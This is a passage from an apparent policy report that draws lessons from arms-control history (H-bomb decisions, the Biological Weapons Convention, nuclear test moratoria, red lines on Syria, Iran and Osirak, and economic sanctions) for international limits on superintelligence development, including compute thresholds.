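Bundy thought Truman was right to build the hydrogen bomb rather than renounce it unilaterally, given those two options. But he thought the United States had missed the chance to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding it, and each country could detect the other's explosion from outside, so Stalin would not have had to admit inspectors. Both countries could have continued theoretical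 research. But the agreement had to come before the first test, and nobody studied the idea in time. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

A State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and the engineer Vannevar Bush revived the idea in 1952. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. Acheson and the defence secretary rejected the proposal, and Truman never saw it.

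The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas led to both Soviet bombs in the table, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity and pressed on either way. *Sakharov's H-bomb* notes that he also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's plan for an agreement. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, but in 1949 he was a 28-year-old scientist with no say in Stalin's decisions. However, he justified his own work on the bomb by the danger of an American monopoly, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. If he had believed an American renunciation, that reason would have been weaker, though the Americans would still have led in atomic bombs.

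Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) drew on newly opened Soviet records and interviews with many of the scientists. Cathcart (1994), in *Fear and loathing in the Soviet nuclear cellar*, concluded from the book that the hope of halting the race through American restraint was "hollow", because Soviet research had its own momentum. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the start of hydrogen bomb studies by the group that included Sakharov to June 1948, 19 months before Truman's announcement. Holloway doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated American restraint, given his "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to a summary by Amok Dispatch. Stalin had already treated the American plan for international control as a way to preserve an American monopoly, according to a 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

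Stalin would also have had a strategic reason to refuse. According to Holloway, by the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only three bombs, including the one it had exploded. The United States had well over a hundred bombs. A pledge to go no further would have preserved a large American lead. China could make the same objection to halting AI development while American companies are ahead.

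This evidence makes it very unlikely that an American example alone would have stopped Soviet research. It is a weaker argument against Bundy's test ban, which would have let research continue and forbidden only testing, the one step outsiders could see. Stalin might well have refused that too, but the United States would have given up almost nothing by offering it, and Truman would have learned something about Soviet intentions from a refusal.

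### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its weapons and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not make either decision conditional on Soviet actions. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and American officials thought nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

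The United States then kept Nixon's promise. The army destroyed its stocks, and the government turned over much of the programme's main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. These were costly signals that also limited the country's later options.

At first the policy appeared to succeed. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. In 1971 it dropped this demand. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

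The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it broke the treaty from the beginning. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a second generation of weapons work that started around the time the treaty opened for signature. In April 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that eventually employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The factories could also make ordinary medical products, which gave them a plausible civilian purpose.

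Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also examine an American campaign that used double agents to give Moscow false information about secret weapons work. If Soviet leaders believed this information, American intelligence officers had helped undermine Nixon's promise. But disbelief does not fully explain the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas show that leading Soviet biologists lobbied for it, partly because military money would help their field catch up with the West. Soviet officials had also been building secret facilities for producing biological weapons since the 1950s, long before Nixon's decision.

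On 2 April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon's renunciation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible, and Meselson later led the research that confirmed it. Outsiders had argued about the cause for 13 years, even though the leak was deadly and happened in a city.

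Western governments learned the programme's real size from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. It was ten times as large as they had suspected. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and the three countries began visiting one another's sites in 1991. Alibek was among the Soviet officials who toured the American facilities that December. The tour convinced him, 22 years after Nixon's announcement, that the United States really had stopped. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

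### Whether Nixon made a mistake

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union, and it may even have made cheating more attractive by leaving Moscow with a capability its rival no longer had. That does not mean Nixon was wrong. The United States gave up weapons its own planners did not expect to need, and it kept its nuclear arsenal. If the American programme had continued, the Soviet one would almost certainly have continued too, with both superpowers developing deadlier germs and training people to use them. American research might also have leaked to Moscow, as the atomic bomb's design had.

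The treaty also outlasted the Soviet Union, which had violated it. It now has 189 parties, and only eight countries have not joined. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons. The ban gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their complaints about the Soviet programme in 1990, and it gave Yeltsin a commitment to return to when he ordered an end to the programme in 1992. In recent years, however, the State Department has accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, and the norm is much less useful if it leads governments to hide their weapons instead of giving them up.

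Nixon's decision looks sensible, but mainly because two decades of Soviet deception did the United States so little harm. Being deceived about superintelligence for that long could be decisive. The Soviet program also suggests that shared danger may not stop a rival from developing a weapon. Biological weapons can spread back to the country that uses them, and a leak killed Soviet citizens in 1979, yet the Soviet leadership continued the program.

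### Nuclear test moratoria

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is far easier to detect than a germ laboratory, because sensors thousands of kilometres away can pick up the blast or fallout. Underground tests are harder to identify, but seismometers can detect all but small ones. Countries that stopped testing could therefore see fairly quickly whether others had also stopped.

| Halt | What the declaring state gave up | Condition | What its rivals did |
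|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1961 | All tests, just after finishing a large series | An informal understanding while talks continued | All three nuclear powers stopped, until Moscow resumed |
| June 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere only | Others must also refrain | The Soviet Union signed a treaty eight weeks later |
| 1985–1987 | All Soviet tests | The United States must join for the halt to last | The United States kept testing |
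| 1991–1996 | All tests | Several governments reserved the right to resume | The other nuclear powers stopped, some only after further tests |

The first attempt to halt nuclear testing failed within months. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series and went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. By early November all three countries had finished their planned tests, and they stopped as negotiations opened in Geneva.

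The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed no agreement to stop nuclear testing, but the halt lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing and would give notice before it did. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb within days. It carried out dozens more tests in the next two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons, on 30 October.

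Everyone could see that Moscow had ended the halt in testing, but it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. This gave the Soviet Union a lead of more than seven months in atmospheric testing, the most informative kind. In 1963 the United States set up a programme to keep its test sites and staff ready. That made it easier to answer a breach, but it also meant that a country observing a ban was spending money to stay ready to leave it.

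### Kennedy's halt and Gorbachev's

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He said this was no substitute for a treaty but might help to achieve one. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July, and on 5 August their governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

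Kennedy's speech is the best example of a declaration that a rival quickly matched, but it was not the only reason for the Soviet response. Khrushchev had agreed to the July talks before Kennedy spoke, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both governments. Both countries also gave up little. They had just completed large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground, which they did for almost three decades. Negotiators had tried for years to ban underground tests too, but they could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes, so they left those tests out of the treaty. China and France refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

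Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined it. He extended it several times and allowed American scientists to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out about two dozen tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

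Gorbachev's offer was conditional, and outsiders could see that he was keeping his word, so neither a condition nor visible compliance guarantees success. The main difference was that President Reagan's officials wanted to develop new warheads and study weapons for missile defence, and they considered testing necessary as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. They also argued that the Soviet Union had completed an unusually busy series of tests just before it stopped, which made its restraint look like a small sacrifice.

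A halt that requires little sacrifice from the declaring state is easier to sustain but also easier to dismiss, and how much the rival must give up matters more than either consideration. Kennedy asked Khrushchev to give up something that both had largely finished with, while Gorbachev asked Reagan to give up work that Reagan still wanted.

Gorbachev announced another halt to Soviet nuclear testing in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. The United States had fewer new warheads to develop after the Cold War, and in October 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month pause against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. Britain had to stop as well because it used the American test site. When President Clinton extended the pause in July 1993, he warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested. China did so that October, and Clinton ordered preparations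 but did not resume testing. France held a final series in 1995 and 1996, China held its last test in July 1996, and the United Nations adopted a comprehensive ban that September.

That treaty has never come into force, but the pause has lasted among the five established nuclear powers, partly because of Clinton's choice. If the United States had treated the first Chinese test as the end of the arrangement, France and Russia would have had an excuse to resume testing too. A strictly conditional promise can collapse at the first breach, even one small enough to tolerate.

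### How far the cases apply to superintelligence

Governments rarely renounce a weapon they badly want, so most historical renunciations gave up little. Nixon gave up weapons of doubtful use, and Kennedy gave up one method of testing. The United States did want the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and chose to build it. We can therefore learn very little from these cases about how a rival would react if a leading power abandoned what both thought might be the most important technology in the world.

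Relations between the countries were also changing when they made their declarations. The halts that the other side matched followed the Cuban missile crisis and the end of the Cold War, while the offer that Washington rejected came when mistrust was still deep. Better relations may have produced both the promise and the response, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of a declaration from the effect of the politics that made it possible.

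The biological case is the most discouraging because a secret superintelligence project, like a germ laboratory, might produce no event that outsiders could see. For now, though, large data centres are easier to find than fermenters. Nixon's experience also suggests that a sincere promise backed by real sacrifices may not convince a suspicious rival until the rival's own experts have inspected the facilities.

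The test bans suggest a more promising design. Fermi, Rabi and later Bundy saw that a ban on testing was easier to police than a ban on the weapon itself, and that nobody could complete the weapon without a test. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on very large training runs. A government could follow Kennedy's example by declaring that it will not exceed a stated amount of compute so long as others do not. It would keep its existing models, as Kennedy kept his bombs, and a rival could match the offer without accepting permanent inferiority in everything else.

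The comparison weakens if better algorithms let developers reach superintelligence without crossing the limit. The Soviet Union's secret preparations in 1961 also show that a rival can get ready to cross a line before doing so openly. The United States could tolerate being seven months behind in atmospheric testing because it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. A country that had stopped at a training threshold would need to know that it could catch up with a rival, or stop it, before the rival's next models made either impossible.

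## How red lines have fared when tested

The test bans lasted only as long as each country was willing to stop testing. A declaration against superintelligence would also threaten countries that kept developing it. Three cases from the Middle East involved similar threats or attacks: the United States threatened Syria over chemical weapons, Israel and the United States threatened Iran over its nuclear programme, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. None of these targets had nuclear weapons, which limits the comparison with China or the United States.

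### Why states advance in small steps

A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state takes without permission because it expects its adversary to let the matter drop. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains it with the example of a thief with a gun who wants a man's wallet. The thief can shoot the man and take the wallet, he can demand it, or he can attempt a fait accompli by grabbing it and betting that the man won't attack him to get it back.

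States have gained territory far more often by seizing it outright than by making threats. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made another state give up land, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*. Of the 36 island seizures in his data, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to a war, and no third country ever fired a shot to defend the victim. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a coalition to enforce a red line on behalf of others.

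Most of these cases involved small islands or remote borderland, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, and governments would care far more about superintelligence. The figures also cover only land that states took, not land they wanted but left alone because a red line deterred them, so they are better evidence of how states get past red lines than of how often red lines fail. Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), but it also leaves out attempts that states never made.

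Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of the land grabs he studied targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. He argues that a red line is vulnerable if it is imprecise, if it leaves ways around it, if outsiders cannot verify a breach, or if it is arbitrary, meaning that a slightly different line would make as much sense.

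Altman and another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, later applied the theory to nuclear programmes. Israel's programme illustrates the problem of imprecise red lines. In the 1960s, Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced.

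Schelling observed that a child told not to go into the water will sit on the bank and put his feet in. Critics of MAIM describe the same tactic, salami slicing. To see why it works, suppose that stopping a rival by force would do a government 30 units of harm, and that the rival plans ten steps that would each do it 10. The government would use force to prevent all ten steps, but not to prevent one. It should act at the first step only if it expects several more, and the rival can always say that this step is the last.

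States rarely take territory little by little in peacetime. Only a few have repeatedly taken land from the same neighbour since 1918. But AI improves gradually, so a rival could approach a red line in small steps without trying to.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, President Obama said that he would reconsider his approach to Syria's civil war if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. The White House concluded the following June that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin, several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more help. Obama's phrase had not clearly ruled out small attacks, and he was unwilling to start a war over one.

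On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government estimated that more than 1,400 people died, although other counts were much lower. Obama prepared to strike. After the British Parliament voted against taking part, he decided to ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 it had given up its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes.

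Obama's critics call this a failure of deterrence, since Syria crossed the line and no strike followed. His defenders call it successful coercion, because the threat of a strike led Syria to give up weapons that bombs could not have safely destroyed. Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to different demands. The threat failed to stop Syria from using chemical weapons, but it later helped make Syria surrender a large stock of them.

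The demand that Syria surrender its chemical weapons had several advantages. American ships were in position to attack, and it was clear what Syria had to do to prevent an attack. President Assad could comply and stay in power. Russia, his most important ally, also wanted him to accept. If China or the United States were building superintelligence, no ally could put comparable pressure on it to stop, and its leaders might think that stopping meant giving up far more than Assad did.

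The agreement did not end chemical attacks. Syria was soon using chlorine. The convention bans chlorine as a weapon, but Syria had not had to surrender it because it has so many ordinary uses. Syria had also kept some sarin. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at an air base. A year later, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France hit three sites with about 100 missiles.

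Limited strikes were easier to order than a war, but Assad could easily survive them, and the 2017 strike did not prevent the chemical attack on Douma. There were no more confirmed attacks on that scale after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government had recaptured the suburbs around Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons. After Assad fell in December 2024, international inspectors learned of more than 100 undeclared sites that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme.

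### Whether backing down weakens later threats

Many critics argued that Obama's decision not to strike Syria would embolden other adversaries, and some blamed it for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Daryl Press gave reasons to doubt such claims in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He found that in the 1930s and during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, leaders judged a threat by whether their opponent had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. They paid little attention to whether the opponent had kept its word before. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders continued to take him seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

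*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, argues that research on crises misses the cases in which a country's reputation prevented a crisis from starting. In their statistical analysis, countries that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. This result can be reconciled with the view that leaders judge threats during a crisis by power and interests, since a reputation for weakness might still invite the challenge that starts the crisis.

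If Press is right, Beijing would judge an American threat against a superintelligence project by whether the United States could stop the project and feared it enough to try, and would care very little about what happened in Syria. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right too, a government should avoid announcing AI limits that it does not expect to enforce. It should also avoid moving the limits it has announced. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warned that constantly shifting lines damage the credibility of the governments that draw them. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, note that an adversary can ignore a red line, but they do not think the United States should stop drawing red lines.

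### Iran just below the line

Natural uranium is less than 1 percent U-235, the isotope that nuclear weapons usually need at a concentration of about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so a country with a large stock of 20 percent uranium can finish the enrichment quickly.

In 2012 the American and Israeli governments had different red lines for Iran. As Hymans and Gratias describe them, Obama's was "no nuclear weapon", while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to deny Iran even the capability to make one. He regarded enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as almost equivalent to a bomb. Obama's line was simple, but a breach would have been hard to detect, because Iran could assemble a weapon in any small workshop. American officials also spoke of enrichment to 90 percent as a decisive step. The Carnegie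 Endowment (2012) warned that naming only this step suggested that Washington would tolerate other weapons work, such as warhead design.

At the United Nations in September 2012, Netanyahu set a red line that inspectors could measure. He drew it across a cartoon of a bomb, at the point where Iran would have enough 20 percent enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. Analysts put this at roughly 240 kilograms of uranium gas. Iran continued to produce the gas but converted much of it into reactor fuel, and its stock stayed below 200 kilograms.

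Netanyahu could reasonably say that his red line had worked. But it covered only one ingredient of a bomb programme, and Iran increased its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 11,000 in August 2012 to about 19,000 in November 2013. This steadily reduced the time Iran would need to cross the line if it decided to. *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) had described Iran as proceeding carefully, and adding centrifuges without crossing the line was consistent with that description.

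### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

In July 2015, under heavy sanctions, Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its uranium enrichment for 15 years in return for sanctions relief. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. The time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb rose to about a year, according to conference proceedings from EUNPDC, a European network of research centres on arms control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's plants and repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits.

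Limits such as 300 kilograms were arbitrary, so under Altman's theory we would expect trouble. But both sides had accepted the figures, inspectors could check them, and Iran benefited from staying below them. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), concludes from almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran that vague agreements fail and precise ones do better, even if the precise ones allow more than the other side would like.

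President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had found no breach of the deal's main limits. Iran stayed within those limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. It started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

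Trump withdrew from the Iran deal without waiting for a breach, so Iran's leaders had less reason to believe that keeping to the next agreement would protect them. In the compliance inequality, the withdrawal raised *q*, the chance that a state is punished even if it complies. Critics of the deal would reply that Iran had never been fully honest, and the IAEA later concluded that it had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites. The deal's main limits would also have expired eventually.

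An American president's promise not to punish a state that stopped short of superintelligence would have the same problem, since the next president could reverse it. A treaty approved by the Senate might be somewhat more durable. Relief that the rival received early and could not easily lose, such as chips already in its data centres, would reassure it more but would also make cheating easier.

After the deal collapsed, American leaders again promised that Iran would never get a weapon. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, thought Iran was probably a month away from enough material for a weapon, and they urged the Biden administration to decide which further advances would justify force. The remaining work on a warhead would be much harder to detect than enrichment because inspectors did not track it. Almost three years later, Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, was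 still asking American policymakers to identify and declare a red line. By then Iran had long passed the limit Netanyahu drew in 2012, and Israel had not openly bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

### What the attacks on Iran left behind

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so Iran had not crossed the line that successive American presidents had drawn. Iran was also in talks with Washington. On 12 June it had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day.

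Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran then suspended inspections. Talks resumed, but Washington broke them off in February 2026, and on February 28 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Nuclear sites were again among their targets. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. According to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and offered to waive sanctions but not permanently end them. Fighting soon resumed, and the 60-day period for reaching a nuclear agreement ran out in August.

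The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) judges that the war had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme by December 2026. Iran still has nuclear material, and the IAEA thinks its most enriched uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where it has seen regular traffic around an entrance. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts this stock at about 441 kilograms. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since June 2025. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

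These attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Iran lost its main enrichment plants and still has no known nuclear weapon. But governments now know much less about what remains, and Iran cites the threat of further attacks as its reason for refusing to discuss inspections, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also fears that others could misuse the information inspectors collect. A state that let inspectors map its data centres would have the same worry, because an attacker could use the map to choose targets.

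Force also did not make Iran more willing to give way. In July 2026, American intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief repeated in November that the enriched uranium would stay in the country.

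An attack on an AI project could leave more of it intact than an attack on a nuclear program would. Uranium is heavy and hard to replace, but a government can copy a trained model's files to several hidden sites before the attack.

### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israel had not publicly declared the reactor a red line, but afterwards Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would stop any enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction.

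In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reassess Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. She found that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme at the time. Some officials wanted one, but the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have monitored it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme, freed a leading physicist from detention to work on it, and switched to enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though other scientists have accused him of exaggerating. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

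Supporters of the strike argue that it still helped, because Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons since the 1970s so that he could fight Israel with less fear of its arsenal. He might therefore have started a serious programme even without the strike. Syria is another counterexample, since it never rebuilt the reactor that Israel secretly destroyed in 2007. Israel kept quiet about that attack so that Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate.

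The difference may be how much each government wanted a weapon and whether it was able to try again. Iraq had oil money, trained scientists and a determined leader, while Syria had relied on North Korean help. A rival capable of building superintelligence would be much more like Iraq than Syria, though with far greater resources. An early strike might turn a half-hearted project into a national priority, which is a serious risk if Beijing is not yet racing to build superintelligence.

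### Scoring three possible AI lines

A red line is more likely to hold if outsiders can see a breach before the rival benefits from it. Netanyahu's limit on Iran's enriched uranium met this test better than Obama's line against an Iranian weapon. The line should also be hard to approach gradually, unlike Obama's line on a "whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria. The response should be proportionate enough that a government would actually order it for a first breach, but severe enough that the rival would rather avoid it. War was too severe a response to the small attacks in Syria, while a night of missile strikes was too mild. Iran added centrifuges while staying under Netanyahu's limit, and Syria used chlorine after giving up its declared chemical weapons, which suggests that a line should also cover other routes to the same goal.

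The table gives three candidate AI lines a rough score from 0 to 2 on each requirement.

| Requirement | Training threshold | Automated AI research | "Superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in time | 1: large data centres are easy to see, but inspectors have to measure the training run | 0: from outside, it looks like ordinary software work | 0: nobody can confirm it until it exists |
| Hard to approach by degrees | 1: a rival can stop just below the number, but both sides know where a breach begins | 0: a laboratory can hand over a little more work each month | 0: each new model may be slightly closer |
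| Response in proportion | 2: others can withhold chips or demand that a cluster shut down | 1: others can demand inspections, but may have little time for anything else | 0: only force would match the danger, and it could come too late |
| Covers other routes | 0: better algorithms need less compute | 1: it misses projects that rely on human researchers | 2: it covers every route |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

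A red line against building superintelligence covers every route to it, but outsiders can see almost none of the work, much as with the red line against an Iranian nuclear weapon. A threshold on AI training is easier to enforce but leaves gaps, like the limit on Iran's 20 percent enriched uranium. A government could use both by declaring that it aims to prevent superintelligence but threatening to respond only to breaches of the threshold.

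A red line on automated research would cover some of what the threshold misses, but it would need people inside the laboratories. Altman thinks that tripwires, such as the Western troops in West Berlin, often deter faits accomplis better than clear statements. Foreign inspectors living beside the largest data centres could serve a similar purpose, because a rival would have to expel or deceive them before crossing the line. Expelling them would be visible, but a state may also keep inspectors out because it has just been bombed, as Iran did.

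The threshold's advantage would shrink as algorithms improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years to remain equally strict. Sixteen H100 chips could perform that many operations in about three days, and satellites could not detect so few chips. Governments could agree in advance on a schedule of reductions so that they did not look like a shifting red line, but they would still end up trying to police very small projects. The MIRI draft's ban on research into more efficient training is meant to avoid this, but breaches could be as hard to detect as automated research.

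## How sanctions have worked against weapons programmes

Most plans for stopping superintelligence would use economic penalties before force. Governments impose sanctions far more often than they bomb reactors, so researchers have had hundreds of cases to study. Researchers still disagree about how well sanctions work, partly because governments don't have to impose them when the threat alone succeeds.

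### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate, from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), is that sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 cases between 1914 and 2000, or 34 percent. The 204 came from 174 original cases, some of which were counted more than once because the goals or targets differed. The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A result of 9 or more counted as a success, so a case needed at least a 3 on both scales.

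| Type of case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest demand, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 30% |
| Target on cordial terms with the sanctioning state | 46% |
| Hostile target | 19% |
| Democratic target | 47% |
| Autocratic target | 28% |

An American demand that China give up superintelligence would be a major demand on a hostile autocracy. Even the 19 percent success rate against hostile targets overstates how well sanctions work on their own, because seven of the nine successes also involved military force or the threat of it, including the two world wars.

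The political scientist Robert Pape thought the overall figure was much too high. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he re-examined an earlier edition of the same research, which had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five, a success rate of about 5 percent. He judged that force had settled 18 of the other claimed successes, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession at all.

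Pape asked whether sanctions can win a major concession by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they helped. Partial success may be of little use against superintelligence, because a rival that slowed its project under pressure could still finish it.

CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) gives a success rate of about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but only about 20 percent for most targeted sanctions, such as those on a single industry. Penalties aimed only at a country's AI companies would be in the less successful group.

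### Counting the sanctions that never happened

Suppose 20 states are considering building a bomb, and all of them face the same threat of sanctions. Fifteen depend heavily on the country making the threat and drop the idea. The other five go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of them gives up. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions that were imposed will find a success rate of 20 percent, even though the threat and the sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 states.

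Political scientists call this a selection effect. Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) explains why it should be common. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so a government that would rather give in than suffer them has good reason to do so before they are imposed. But only five of the 116 cases in the dataset most researchers then used had ended at the threat stage, and four of those five were complete successes.

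Threats over security are often secret, so Drezner tested the idea on American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. Many of these disputes ended before any sanctions began, and these produced significantly larger concessions than the disputes where sanctions were imposed. Drezner defends the comparison with security disputes partly on the grounds that most of them also involve modest demands. That defence does not apply to superintelligence, which a rival might consider more important than anything else it could trade away.

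Researchers have since built a larger dataset, TIES, that records threats as well as sanctions. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites research using it that found threats of severe costs far more effective than threats of mild ones. Drezner's earlier modelling gives a reason even severe threats can fail between adversaries. Each side expects more disputes and fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one.

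### Miller's study of nuclear sanctions

Nicholas Miller, who worked with Altman on nuclear red lines, looked for the same selection effect in the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

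The study relies on a change in American law. In 1976 Congress adopted the Symington Amendment, which barred most aid to any country that traded in uranium enrichment technology outside international safeguards. The Glenn Amendment, passed a year later, covered reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel) and nuclear tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the president must make a formal finding when reliable information points to a breach, and cannot simply decline to apply these laws. After 1976, a government had to expect a penalty for its programme and could no longer reasonably hope that the United States would overlook it.

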